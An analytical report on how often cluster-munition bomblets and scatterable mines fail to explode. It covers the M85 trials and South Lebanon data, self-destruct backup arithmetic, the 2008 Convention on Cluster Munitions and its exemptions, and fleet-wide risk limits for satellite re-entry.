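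Human error is almost absent from range tests, where crews have time to plan and check their work. In combat, a tired or frightened crew may handle shells roughly or set the timer wrongly. On steep ground, a small mistake in the distance to the target can make a shell open too close to the ground for the bomblets to arm. Such mistakes could account for some of the shells that opened badly, but King and colleagues excluded those shells, so the mistakes can't explain much of the 10 percent rate. The Israeli crews were also firing from their own territory under relatively little pressure.

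Unlike human error, collisions between bomblets also happen on test ranges. The researchers saw collision damage on duds from both Norway and Lebanon. Collisions therefore help explain why M85s fail, but they help explain the higher failure rate in war only if they are more common there, for example because shells spin faster.

None of these causes clearly explains why the failure rate was roughly nine times as high in Lebanon as in Norway. The condition of the duds suggests another cause. As a share of the bomblets fired, armed duds were about 50 times as common in Lebanon as in Norway, but unarmed duds were only about five times as common.

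Spin and collisions tend to disrupt a bomblet before it finishes arming, so if an armed bomblet hits hard ground and doesn't explode, the most likely cause is a faulty detonator or another faulty explosive part. Ageing, poor storage or a bad production batch could cause such a fault. The Norwegian trial could not have revealed a defect confined to Israel's bomblets because it used newer ones from a German-made shell.

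So the gap may reflect differences between the two stocks as well as between testing and war. Separating these causes would require firing bomblets from the same batch on a range and in combat, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. This uncertainty makes any general multiplier taken from the M85, such as "expect ten times as many duds in war", less reliable. Buyers still have reason to worry, though, because a successful test of one stock may not apply to another stock of the same model.

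In its 2025 notice accompanying the re-release of the M85 study, Norwegian People's Aid rejected claims that anyone could make a bomblet with a 1 percent failure rate in combat. One study of one model can't prove that such a bomblet is impossible. But King and colleagues judged the M85 to be among the best-made bomblets of its type, so a manufacturer who says that a similar mechanical design will fail a tenth as often should have to prove it.

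### What the Pentagon did not measure

The Defense Science Board set out in 2004 to assess how often American munitions failed in combat, but it could not. Strike reports could at best put limits on a failure rate, and recording where duds lay was not standard practice. The board found no statistically significant data from outside proving grounds and no effort to collect any.

The Pentagon tested ammunition when it accepted a new batch and at intervals during storage. But the storage tests normally took place in ideal conditions, such as on hard-packed desert soil. The board learned that many of the most troublesome munitions failed more often after rain, among trees or in marshes. Mission planners had received no specific guidance on how much worse the weapons would perform in those conditions.

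The M85 study, published two years later, partly answers the board's complaint that outsiders' counts were unscientific. King and colleagues recorded individual duds, explained which shells they had left out and gave no firm rate where the evidence was poor. However, their sample was not random, and they had to infer the number of shells. An army with its own firing records could have avoided both problems.

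The board found that the Pentagon's 1 percent limit discouraged realistic testing. The limit applied to results from batch tests, so anybody who fired the same bomblets into a marsh risked getting a higher failure rate that others could mistake for a violation. Officials had little reason to look for conditions in which a weapon performed badly. A limit could avoid this problem if it applied to one standard test and a separate rule required the armed forces to measure failures on difficult ground and give the results to planners.

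Public information does not make clear whether the armed forces have adopted the wider range of test conditions that the board recommended. In March 2026, members of Congress still had to ask how the army had tested its new XM1208 shell.

The board's second recommendation was a database of the type, number and location of munitions fired, which all the armed forces could use during and immediately after combat. It would have given King and colleagues the number they had to reconstruct from debris. The board also suggested putting radio tags on the containers that carry bomblets, at an estimated 50 cents to $25 per tag before installation. Tagging every old bomblet would cost more than it was worth, but a tagged container could show clearance teams where to search.

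American forces have had few chances since 2005 to build such a record from their own attacks. The shells sent to Ukraine offered another. If Ukraine recorded where it fired them, those records could be very useful to clearance teams after the war.

The board also wanted manufacturers to receive information about failures in combat, and suggested putting people trained in weapons purchasing on the teams that examine battlefields. A manufacturer has to know whether a fuze jammed, failed to arm or had a bad detonator, not just the failure rate, before it can change the design or the production process. The Lebanese duds provided this kind of evidence, but researchers working for campaigners and a foreign government collected it, not the army that had fired the bomblets. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an equivalent study since 2005.

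### Counts from recent wars

More recent wars have produced many photographs of duds and some large clearance totals, but few usable failure rates. Mine Action Review's *Clearing CMR 2026 Ukraine* (2026) cites national data showing that 25,893 bomblets were destroyed in Ukraine, including some that security and defence forces destroyed during operations. If all of these were duds and teams had found every dud, the two sides would have fired about 2.6 million bomblets at a 1 percent failure rate, or about 86,000 at 30 percent. Nobody can calculate the actual rate without knowing how many bomblets were fired, and many duds are still in the ground.

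Even a single attack can be difficult to reconstruct. Human Rights Watch (2026) investigated two strikes on the Israeli town of Metula in March 2026. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, claimed responsibility for rocket attacks there on both days but denied using or possessing cluster munitions. After the first strike, a resident said soldiers had counted about 50 craters, and a neighbour reported several unexploded bomblets outside her house. Investigators suspect the rocket was of a type that carries 45 to 56 bomblets.

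If one rocket carried 56 bomblets and 50 exploded, six were duds, or about 11 percent. If it carried 45, there were more craters than bomblets, so either the count was wrong or more than one rocket had landed. By the time researchers visited in May, workers had repaved the road, and only seven craters were still identifiable.

A video of the second strike shows about 30 small explosions. If that rocket was of the same type and all its explosions were visible, between a third and nearly half of its bomblets failed. But a camera can easily miss explosions that happen outside the frame or at almost the same time. The apparent difference between the two attacks may come entirely from counting craters after the first and flashes in the second.

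Iran's missile attacks on Israel present a different problem because the number of bomblets per missile varies. Human Rights Watch (2026) examined 30 videos from March 2026. Most show 21 to 25 objects falling with each missile, but two show at least 65. A CNN report carried by KEYT gives similar loads, about 24 bomblets for most missiles and up to 80 for one type. Two duds would mean a failure rate of about 8 percent for a missile carrying 24 bomblets but 2.5 percent for one carrying 80, and someone who finds a dud may not know which missile dropped it.

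The bomblets also land too far apart for the method used in Lebanon. The Israeli military reported that one missile scattered about 20 of them over a radius of 8 kilometres, or an average of one per 10 square kilometres, according to OSMP, an online collection of munition photographs. An M85 shell drops 49 bomblets over at most about three hectares, where a small team can search for every dud.

Some bomblets certainly failed to explode. Israel National News reported that, after a barrage in June 2025, Israel's Home Front Command warned that some of the bomblets had not exploded. Amnesty International referred to a "high dud rate" when it warned of further casualties from that war. Human Rights Watch found six photographs of unexploded bomblets from March 2026 but could not establish where the photographs were taken.

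Israeli authorities are probably best placed to calculate a failure rate. They track incoming missiles, and residents of a crowded city are likely to report both explosions and duds. If police and bomb disposal teams recorded each impact, they could match many of the duds to particular missiles. That rate would still apply mainly to bomblets that fall on streets and buildings, and might be too low for the same weapon on farmland.

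## Can a self-destruct mechanism make up for failures?

When a manufacturer can't make one fuze reliable enough at a reasonable price, it can add a second mechanism to explode the bomblet if the first does not. If the main mechanism fails with probability p and the backup independently fails with probability q, the bomblet stays dangerous with probability p × q. A main fuze that fails 5 percent of the time and a backup that fails 10 percent of the time would leave 0.5 percent of bomblets as duds. The two mechanisms would meet a 1 percent limit that neither could meet alone, and a million bomblets would leave 5,000 duds instead of 50,000.

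The multiplication is valid only if the backup is as likely to work after a failure of the main mechanism as at any other time. Suppose that a share c of the main mechanism's failures have a cause that also disables the backup. The dud rate is then:

p × [c + (1 − c) × q]

If c is 20 percent in the example, the dud rate is 1.4 percent, and a million bomblets leave 14,000 duds. Even a backup that never failed independently would leave a dud rate of p × c, or 1 percent.

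In the M85 bomblet, a single fault can disable both the impact trigger and the self-destruct mechanism. King and colleagues explain that neither can work unless the bomblet has finished arming. The two mechanisms also share a part at the end of the firing chain, so a fault in that part disables both.

### What the backup did in Norway

Sensors at the Norwegian range could distinguish explosions on impact from those that the self-destruct mechanism caused a few seconds later. This makes it possible to break down the results of the 2006 trial:

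| Outcome | Bomblets |
|---|---|
| Exploded without the self-destruct mechanism | 9,278 |
| Self-destruct mechanism exploded the bomblet | 26 |
| Bomblet armed, but neither mechanism exploded it | 9 |
| Bomblet never finished arming, so neither mechanism could act | 95 |
| Total | 9,408 |

The main fuze failed in 130 bomblets, or 1.38 percent. The backup detonated 26 of those, or one in five, which reduced the failure rate to 1.11 percent.

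Of the 35 self-destruct mechanisms that had a chance to act, 9 failed, or 26 percent. Multiplying the two failure rates, 1.38 percent and 26 percent, would have predicted about 33 duds. There were 104, because 95 of the 130 failures had a cause that also disabled the backup. Even a perfect self-destruct mechanism would have left those 95 duds, or 1.01 percent of the bomblets, so the M85 would still have been just over Norway's limit.

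The 26 percent figure comes from 9 failures in 35, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 43 percent, and it would be wider if bomblets from the same shell tended to fail together. The 2006 result fits earlier Norwegian tests, which put the mechanism's reliability at 70 to 80 percent, and none of these tests suggests that the backup almost always works.

### Why hard ground hardly tests a backup

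Only 35 backups were needed in Norway because the bomblets landed on hard gravel, where the impact trigger rarely fails. Showing that the backup fails less than 1 percent of the time requires 299 successes. At the Norwegian rate, a crew would have to fire about 80,000 bomblets, in 1,640 shells, to test the backup that many times. At Dullum's price of €3,000 a shell, that would cost nearly €5 million.

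A crew could instead disable the main fuze so that every bomblet tested the backup. This would be far cheaper, but it would only measure how often the backup works in bomblets that otherwise work. In use, the backup is needed when something else in the bomblet has already gone wrong, and the same fault may have damaged the backup too.

King and colleagues rightly argue that testing on hard ground hides problems with the self-destruct mechanism, but it also hides much of the mechanism's value as a backup. Suppose mud prevents 10 percent of armed bomblets from exploding on impact, while 1 percent of all bomblets still never arm. Without a backup, about 11 percent would become duds. With a backup that fails 26 percent of the time, about 3.5 percent would. The mechanism removed a fifth of the duds on gravel, but it would remove two-thirds of them in mud, provided that the mud did not also affect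 the backup.

Uncertainty about the backup's failure rate also matters much more in mud. In this example, the dud rate is 2.2 percent if the backup's true failure rate is 12 percent, and 5.3 percent if it is 43 percent. On the Norwegian range, the same difference would have changed the total by about 11 duds out of more than 100.

In South Lebanon, both the main fuze and the self-destruct backup failed in about 5 percent of the M85 bomblets. If the backup failed a quarter of the time, as in Norway, the main fuze would have had to fail in about 20 percent of bomblets, mostly on hard ground. In Norway, the main fuze failed in fewer than 0.4 percent of those that armed. A more likely explanation is a fault in the part that the two mechanisms share. The backup may also have aged badly. Leon Springer, an American fuze specialist, pointed out that the delay components in such mechanisms are especially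 sensitive to age and storage conditions.

The M85 failed less often in Lebanon than the older American bomblets, which had no self-destruct mechanism. King and colleagues could not establish how much of the difference came from the mechanism, because the M85 was also newer and better made.

A self-destruct mechanism also has disadvantages. If a shell opens too high, the mechanism can explode a bomblet before it lands. An armed dud with two possible triggers is harder to dispose of than a dud with one. King and colleagues also cite Human Rights Watch's finding that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85.

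Cost is another obstacle. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a review of American landmine use in the 1991 Gulf War, the army estimated in 1994 that converting or replacing nearly a billion bomblets to give them self-destruct fuzes would cost about $29 billion. A 1996 estimate was $11 billion to $12 billion. The army also calculated that adding the fuzes to the bomblets used on a battlefield would cost about as much as clearing the duds they would otherwise leave. Since the fuzes would also prevent injuries, they would seem worth adding if an army knew in advance which bomblets it would fire. It doesn't, so it would have to convert many that it never used. In 2000 the Pentagon told Congress that it did not plan to convert its old stock.

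### Mines with two ways to stop working

Scatterable landmines back up self-destruction with self-deactivation, the loss of a part that the device needs to function. Aircraft or artillery scatter these mines on the surface, where a person or vehicle can trigger them. An American crew usually sets them to explode by themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If a mine doesn't explode, its battery should run down within 120 days, leaving it unable to detect a target.

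Limits for both mechanisms appear in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, which belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They apply to all scatterable mines aimed at people, and to hand-laid ones outside marked and guarded areas:

- No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- No more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days, taking both mechanisms together.

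If the two mechanisms were independent, a self-destruct mechanism that failed 10 percent of the time, the most the first limit allows, would need a battery backup that failed no more than 1 percent of the time, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. A manufacturer could test the mechanisms separately, with 29 successes for the first and 299 for the second, but multiplying the results would leave out failures of both mechanisms from a common cause, which count toward the protocol's combined limit. Testing the combined failure rate directly takes 2,995 mines without a failure.

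The protocol is less strict about what counts as a failure. Both limits apply only to activated mines, so they exclude any that never armed. A mine with a dead battery also counts as a success, even though it still contains explosive. This way of counting resembles the "hazardous dud rate" that Israel Military Industries used for the M85. However, the protocol does ban devices that could set off a mine when somebody tampers with it after the mine has stopped working.

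The protocol sets no failure rates for scatterable mines aimed at vehicles. It requires only that, "to the extent feasible", these mines have an effective self-destruct or neutralising mechanism and a self-deactivating backup.

### What the Pentagon claimed and what Kuwait showed

The Pentagon told GAO that its mines were far more reliable than the treaty required. It put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99 percent and of self-deactivation at more than 99.999 percent. It cited 14 years of range tests on nearly 67,000 mines, after which no live mines remained.

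Finding no live mines among 67,000 gives an upper confidence bound of about 0.0045 percent, or one in 22,000. This strongly supports the 99.99 percent claim under test conditions, but supporting a claim of 99.999 percent would require testing about 300,000 mines. The tests may also have provided little evidence about the batteries, because if 99.99 percent of the mines had already exploded as planned, only about seven would have been left to run down. Multiplying the two claimed failure rates gives one live mine in a billion, which no range test could confirm.

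American forces used about 118,000 of these mines in the Gulf War. At a failure rate of 0.01 percent, about 12 would have failed to self-destruct. But Conventional Munitions Systems, an American company that cleared one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait, reported finding 1,977. Its staff said the mines had not self-destructed as designed and treated them as hazardous.

Other American sources gave much higher failure rates than the Pentagon did. The army's 1998 field manual stated that 2 to 5 percent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. At that rate, about 2,400 to 5,900 of those used in the war would have failed. A 2000 army study found that one type of artillery-fired anti-tank mine had dud rates above 7 percent with a short timer and above 10 percent with a long one. According to the Pentagon, all American mines had used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation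 design since 1970, so GAO noted that similar failures could affect other models. The United States had about 15 million self-destructing mines in stock in 2002.

### Was the Kuwait count reliable?

The Pentagon called GAO's report flawed and the company's data unreliable. It suggested that the clearance teams might have misidentified some mines or confused their names. The company's count of artillery-fired anti-tank mines is good evidence of such errors, because the company listed 746 and the Pentagon had recorded firing only 432 in the whole war. Nobody has explained the difference, and GAO did not examine the records behind the company's report.

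GAO replied that the Pentagon had offered no alternative figures. The company had little reason to inflate its count, because Kuwait paid it by the area cleared rather than the number of items found. The Pentagon's own manager for mine programmes had visited the operation in 1992 and judged its training and record-keeping thorough and accurate. The army later used the same data to estimate the cost of clearing duds, and the Pentagon used those estimates in a report to Congress.

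Leaving out every artillery-fired mine removes the most doubtful entries and leaves 1,046 Gator mines, the type dropped by aircraft, out of 116,770 used in the war. This is 0.9 percent, about 90 times the claimed failure rate of 0.01 percent, from just one sector. The claimed rate would produce only about 12 failures, so nearly 99 percent of the 1,046 would have to be misidentified for it to be correct. American forces might also have used more mines than they recorded, but they would have had to drop about 10 million Gators for 1,046 failures to match the claimed rate.

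The two sides may, however, have been counting different things. Among Gator mines that survived landing in tests, 3 percent of the anti-tank mines and 5 percent of the anti-personnel mines never armed. At those rates, the Gulf War would have left about 4,000 unarmed Gators even if every armed one had self-destructed. A test of another American mine, the Volcano, had a similar result. Of 564 mines, 24 did not arm and only one was what the testers called a hazardous dud.

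So the self-destruct mechanism could have worked almost perfectly in armed mines while leaving thousands of unarmed ones on the ground, just as a perfect backup would have left 95 M85 duds in Norway. This explanation fits the anti-personnel Gators less well. The company found 841 of them, about 3 percent of all those dropped in the war, and aircraft had also dropped Gators across Iraq. If all 841 were unarmed, well over half of the expected unarmed ones must have landed in this sector. That is possible, because the sector included Al Jaber airbase, where American aircraft had dropped concentrations of mines.

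The Kuwait count shows that 99.99 percent was a poor guide to how many mines would be left. Whichever mechanism was at fault, a commander who took the figure to mean 12 mines in the whole theatre would have been badly wrong. The count cannot establish how often the self-destruct mechanism itself failed, because there is no record of which mines had armed.

### Acting and running out

A self-destruct mechanism has to activate at the right moment. If it never starts, or if age or damage breaks any part of it, the device still contains its explosive. When the mechanism works, it removes the explosive, so nobody has to clear the device afterwards, but it can injure anyone nearby.

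Self-deactivation does not require the mine to do anything at the end of its life, because the battery runs down whether or not the electronics still work. Damage that drains the battery early only makes the mine inert sooner. If one battery powers both the sensor and the self-destruct mechanism, a dead battery stops the mine from destroying itself but also from detecting a target, so the shared fault makes the mine safer. A shared fault in the M85 instead leaves a bomblet that somebody may later set off by handling it.

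A mine that relies on its battery running out can kill until the battery is flat, which may take longer than expected. Even then, something other than the battery may set off the explosive, because a dead battery doesn't make the explosive itself stable. Clearance workers in Kuwait told GAO that they had seen what they thought were Gator mines explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, when the batteries should have been dead for months. They suspected the desert heat. This is their impression, not a measured rate.

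Nobody can tell by looking at a mine whether its battery is flat, so a clearance team has to treat every mine as live. Self-deactivation can therefore reduce injuries without reducing the amount of clearance work. It also doesn't work for mechanical bomblets that don't depend on a battery.

Neither mechanism protects people before it takes effect. An army report after the Gulf War stated that the air force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and that American units had unknowingly moved through the minefields. Even a timer that worked perfectly would not have protected any unit that arrived before it ran out.

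The same type of mine appears to have been used again in 2026. According to CBS News, the research group Bellingcat published images in March of mines that three weapons experts identified as anti-tank Gators. Iranian state media said that some had exploded after people handled them and that several people had died. US Central Command declined to comment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had written in a memo that limits on landmine use would be set case by case. In early April, Central Command released photographs of F-16 fighters each carrying four cluster bombs, which The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) identified as the mine-dispensing kind.

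In 2002, the air force's version of the Gator bomb held 94 mines. At the rates in the army's manual, 8 to 19 of the 376 mines in four such bombs would fail to self-destruct. TWZ, a defence news site, reports that crews can still choose between the same three timer settings as in 1991. People on the ground cannot tell which one a crew chose, so American bomb disposal procedures for Gators are based on the longest setting, 15 days, plus a margin of half. Teams wait 22 days, then normally destroy whatever is left from a distance.

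## Why did the 2008 treaty reject a maximum failure rate?

In February 2007, governments meeting in Oslo agreed to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", but they did not settle which weapons that meant. According to King and colleagues, more than 90 countries had joined the talks by the end of the year, and almost all were willing to give up older weapons with large numbers of free-falling bomblets. They disagreed about newer bomblets with self-destruct mechanisms.

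Some governments wanted to ban only bomblets without a self-destruct mechanism, and Britain circulated a draft treaty along these lines. Others wanted to add a maximum failure rate, such as 1 percent. Austria and Norway had suspended the use of their own M85 self-destruct bomblets and opposed any exemption for bomblets of this kind. The countries had to choose by May 2008, when they met in Dublin to agree on a final text.

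### The argument over a percentage

A maximum failure rate encourages manufacturers to build more reliable bomblets. In South Lebanon, the M85 failed significantly less often than the older American bomblets, and a treaty that bans both gives manufacturers no reason to build the better one. A maximum rate would also have let armies keep a useful weapon. The United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a legal history of the treaty, accepts that bomblets have some military advantages over a single warhead of similar power. For instance, they can damage much more of an airstrip than one bomb, which damages it in only one place.

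A maximum failure rate might also have attracted more of the countries that owned the weapons, although a strict limit would have cost some of them nearly as much as a ban. The Congressional Research Service lists the United States, Russia, China, Israel, Egypt, India and Pakistan among those that stayed out of the talks. China, Russia and South Korea said they could not afford to replace all their bomblets with more advanced ones, and almost none of the American stock had a self-destruct device.

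King and colleagues published their M85 study five months before the Dublin meeting. Supporters of an exemption had treated the M85 as the best bomblet available, so its failure rate of around 10 percent in Lebanon damaged their case. But the researchers objected mainly that nobody could check whether a weapon met the limit. The M85 had met a 1 percent limit in some trials and missed it in others. Countries had not agreed on a standard test, so each government and manufacturer would have judged its own weapons.

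Negotiators could have dealt with part of this objection by writing a standard test into the treaty, done on soft ground with old ammunition and outside observers. This was possible, but it would have been expensive, and armies don't like showing outsiders how their weapons perform.

Two other objections would have remained even with better testing. If armies had fired all 179 million bomblets that treaty members have since destroyed, a failure rate of 1 percent would still have left about 1.8 million duds. And a lower failure rate does not protect civilians during the attack itself.

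The treaty that countries adopted on 30 May 2008 sets no maximum failure rate. Britain dropped its proposal during the Dublin talks and gave up its M85 submunitions.

### What Article 2 permits

Article 2 of the treaty, as published by the United Nations, defines a cluster munition broadly, as a weapon that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts a few kinds of weapon, such as those that release only smoke or flares and those designed solely for air defence. The relevant exemption covers weapons designed to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions", which must meet five conditions.

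| Condition | What it mainly limits | The M85 shell |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | The number of duds and the area under attack | 49 bomblets |
| Each weighs more than 4 kilograms | The number that fit in one weapon | Just under 300 grams each |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Hits on people and things other than the target | No sensor |
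| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Lasting hazard | A self-destruct mechanism, but not an electronic one |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Lasting hazard | None |

The weight condition also excludes the small bomblets that children are most likely to pick up and carry home. A submunition at the minimum weight is more than 13 times as heavy as an M85.

To qualify for the exception, a weapon must meet all five conditions. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* points out that a weapon meeting only four is still illegal for members, though the Congressional Research Service summarises the exception as if a sensor or an electronic self-destruct feature were enough. The American army's new XM1208 shell meets the first condition because it has nine bomblets, but they don't each seek out a target. Members of the treaty therefore may not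 buy it, even if its dud rate really is below 1 percent.

The main drawback of defining banned weapons by their design is that the treaty treats the XM1208 the same way as an M26 rocket with 644 bomblets, even though the XM1208 would probably leave far fewer duds. The advantage is that governments can apply the rule without firing anything. An inspector can take a weapon apart, count and weigh the submunitions, and look for the sensor, the electronics and the battery. The result of that inspection doesn't depend on how old the ammunition is or whether it lands in mud.

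### Have the permitted weapons proved reliable?

Article 2 requires only that a submunition be "designed to" find a target and "equipped with" the two safety features, so a weapon whose self-destruct mechanism usually failed would still be legal. Most weapons that meet the conditions are sensor-fuzed shells such as BONUS, which cost too much to test in large numbers. American forces fired too few similar shells in Iraq to establish that their dud rate was below 1 percent.

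European-made shells of this kind have since been fired in Ukraine, but no combat failure rate seems to have been published for any exempted weapon. The closest evidence comes from Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition used the American CBU-105 bomb in 2015. It releases 40 sensor-fuzed warheads, too many for the exception, but each has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. The manufacturer claimed a failure rate below 1 percent. Human Rights Watch found unexploded warheads at several strike sites, some still attached to the canisters that should have released them. Its investigators could not calculate a rate, but the finds show that these features don't always work either, particularly when an earlier stage fails.

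The condition on numbers makes this uncertainty less serious because it keeps the number of duds per weapon small, whatever the failure rate. A shell carrying two submunitions with a 10 percent failure rate would leave an average of 0.2 duds, compared with 0.49 for an M85 shell with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent. Even if all nine submunitions in the largest permitted load failed, they would leave only as many duds as an M26 rocket with a failure rate of 1.4 percent. However, a heavier dud may do more damage if it explodes, and an army can still fire as many of these shells as it likes.

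The treaty has no similar protection against a sensor that selects the wrong target. It does not require a submunition to distinguish a tank from a bus, and it sets no limit on how often one may strike a target the crew did not intend.

### The rival protocol of 2011

Several of the countries that stayed away from Dublin preferred to negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the older treaty that also limits scatterable mines. Its members, which include the main military powers, decide by consensus. According to the Congressional Research Service, they agreed in 2007 to negotiate on cluster munitions, held talks through 2008 and 2009, and failed to agree on a draft protocol in November 2011.

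The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones would have needed at least one safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism, or a dud rate of no more than 1 percent. Governments could have delayed the requirement for newer weapons by up to 12 years. The United States supported the draft because it would have restricted large producers that had rejected the 2008 treaty. Many members of that treaty and the International Committee of the Red Cross opposed the draft because it would have given legal approval to weapons the treaty had just banned.

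The standard was technically weak. The M85 would have qualified because it had a self-destruct mechanism, regardless of its failure rate in Lebanon. A weapon without such a mechanism could have qualified through the kind of range test that had understated the M85's failure rate.

The supporters did have a point, though, that the protocol would have covered countries that the 2008 treaty does not reach. The older American rockets and 155-millimetre shells had no self-destruct mechanism and had failure rates above 1 percent even by the Pentagon's figures. If the protocol had taken effect soon after 2011, its 12-year deadline would have passed by the mid-2020s, and these weapons would have become illegal for those countries. They might not have complied. The Pentagon set a similar deadline for 2018 and abandoned it, although a government can drop an internal policy more easily than a treaty.

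### Members, stocks and casualties

The 2008 treaty came into force in August 2010. It now has 112 members, and another 12 countries have signed but not ratified it. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed case of a member using, making or transferring cluster munitions after joining. Forty-two members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million weapons containing 179 million bomblets. In 2004, the United States alone held about four times as many bomblets.

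Only six members still keep live cluster munitions, as the treaty allows for research and training. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the annual survey, says Germany has the most, with 3,150 bomblets.

Clearance has gone more slowly. Members released 114 square kilometres of land in 2025, 15 percent more than the year before, and destroyed 64,898 bomblets and other remnants. But no member finished clearing its land that year, and members have asked for 22 deadline extensions since the treaty began. They and their donors spent about $116 million on the problem in 2025, or roughly $1,800 for each item destroyed. That figure is rough because some of the money paid for surveys that found nothing. At that price, clearing the five or so duds that a typical M85 shell left in Lebanon would cost about $9,000, much more than the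 shell itself.

In September 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that annual casualties from cluster munitions had fallen substantially since 2008. But the total for 2025 was 1,063, the third highest since 2010, according to B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026). The highest was 1,172 in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. All of the recorded attack casualties in 2025 were in Ukraine and Myanmar, neither of which has joined the treaty. The rise is therefore weak evidence of whether members keep their promises, but it does show that the treaty gives people little protection in a war between countries that haven't joined it.

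Members have a good record partly because countries that expect to need cluster munitions tend not to join. All 18 countries that still produce the weapons, or reserve the right to, are outside the treaty. However, Britain, France and Germany did join and gave up large stocks.

Campaigners also hope that the treaty will make other countries reluctant to use the weapons. In December 2025, 138 countries, including 25 non-members, voted for an annual United Nations resolution supporting it. Only Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, which the United States had never done before.

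The reluctance has clear limits. Thailand used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025, and Heng Ratana, the head of Cambodia's mine clearance agency, put the number of bomblets at 6 to 7 million. According to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026), he said they included M85s. His figure is higher than the estimated four million used in South Lebanon in 2006. Firing that many would have taken roughly 70,000 to 80,000 shells, even if each carried 88 bomblets. The figure comes from one side in the conflict and needs checking. If it is right, a 1 percent failure rate would have left 60,000 to 70,000 duds, and a 10 percent rate ten times as many.

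Members met in Vientiane, Laos, in September 2026 to review the treaty. According to Heng Ratana, they condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone. CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) describes their new five-year action plan as going further than earlier plans on environmental damage.

### Lithuania's withdrawal

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty. Its government argued that Russia had never accepted the ban and was using cluster munitions in Ukraine, and that a small country on Russia's border could not safely rule out an effective means of defence. Lithuania had no cluster munitions at the time, so leaving only gave it the option to acquire them. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, which also border Russia, had never joined.

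The treaty does have a drawback for a country in this position. The sensor-fuzed shells that Article 2 permits are designed to destroy vehicles, so they are a poor replacement for bomblets against infantry spread across a field, which is how Russia has often attacked in Ukraine.

But Lithuania, like Ukraine, would fire the weapons mostly at its own territory and would be left with the duds. Guided rockets and armed drones can now do some of the same work. The treaty also allows members to fight alongside allies that have not joined, so Lithuania could have stayed in and still cooperated with American forces.

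Other members responded in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026), a draft that Laos circulated in July. It expresses deep regret at the withdrawal and concern that other countries might follow, and asserts that the harm to civilians outweighs "any perceived military utility". The draft gives no calculation to support this, and Lithuania's government evidently weighed harm and utility differently. No army has published data from Ukraine that would help with the comparison, such as how many ordinary shells or drones it takes to match the effect of one shell with bomblets.

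No other member has left so far, but the war has created another problem for the treaty. According to Handicap International, the American notice about sending Türkiye's old shells and rockets to Ukraine lists private companies from Türkiye, the United States and Bulgaria as handling the shipment. Bulgaria is a member, and Article 1 forbids members to help anyone transfer cluster munitions. If the shipment goes ahead as planned, its government will have to stop the Bulgarian company from taking part or explain why the company's work doesn't count as help.

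## Should a limit apply to each device or to the whole fleet?

The 2008 treaty limits how many submunitions a permitted weapon may carry, but not how many of those weapons an army may fire. The American 1 percent limit applies no matter how many submunitions the army uses. These are per-unit limits, which cap failures or harm for each device, hour, mile or task, whatever the size of the fleet. A fleet limit caps the total expected failures or harm from all the devices. Regulators of satellites and driverless cars have had to consider both, because one company can now operate thousands of nearly identical machines in orbit or on public streets.

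### The 1 in 10,000 rule

Companies usually dispose of satellites in low orbits by letting them fall into the atmosphere, where most of the material burns up. Under a US government guideline dating from 2001, the risk that any one re-entry kills or seriously injures somebody on the ground should be less than 1 in 10,000. The calculation includes every surviving fragment that would land with more than 15 joules of energy, roughly that of a hailstone 4 centimetres across. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites, made this guideline a requirement.

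The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses rocket launches. Its 2023 report to Congress, *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations*, explains how engineers apply the rule. They estimate how much debris will survive reentry and convert it into a casualty area, the area in which the debris would hit anyone standing there. They then account for how many people live beneath the orbit. For most orbits, a casualty area of about 7 square metres corresponds to a risk of 1 in 10,000.

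The FAA commissioned the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research group, to estimate the total risk from 12 large constellations that companies had proposed by March 2021. If the companies built them all, 54,902 satellites would be in orbit in 2035, and about 9,800 would re-enter each year. At a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 each, the expected number of casualties would be:

9,800 × 1/10,000 = 0.98 a year

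Aerospace's own estimate was 0.61 casualties a year, an average risk of about 1 in 16,000 per satellite. The average satellite would meet the limit, yet the constellations would kill or seriously injure somebody about every 20 months. The estimate for everything that fell from orbit in 2021 was 0.072 casualties, a rate of one every 14 years.

The 2035 figure is an average of 0.61 casualties a year, although the FAA describes it as a 61 percent chance of a death. If re-entries are independent, the chance of at least one casualty in a year is about 46 percent, because some years would have more than one. The FAA also estimated a 0.07 percent chance per year that debris would bring down an aircraft, or about once in 1,400 years, but such an accident would probably kill everybody on board.

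In 2035, any one person's annual risk from space debris would be less than 1 in 10 billion. The FAA argues that individual risk is the better measure because casualties from space debris are so rare. It is a reasonable measure for somebody deciding whether to worry about satellites, but a regulator is responsible for everybody under the orbit, and the individual risk hardly changes when a company adds another thousand satellites.

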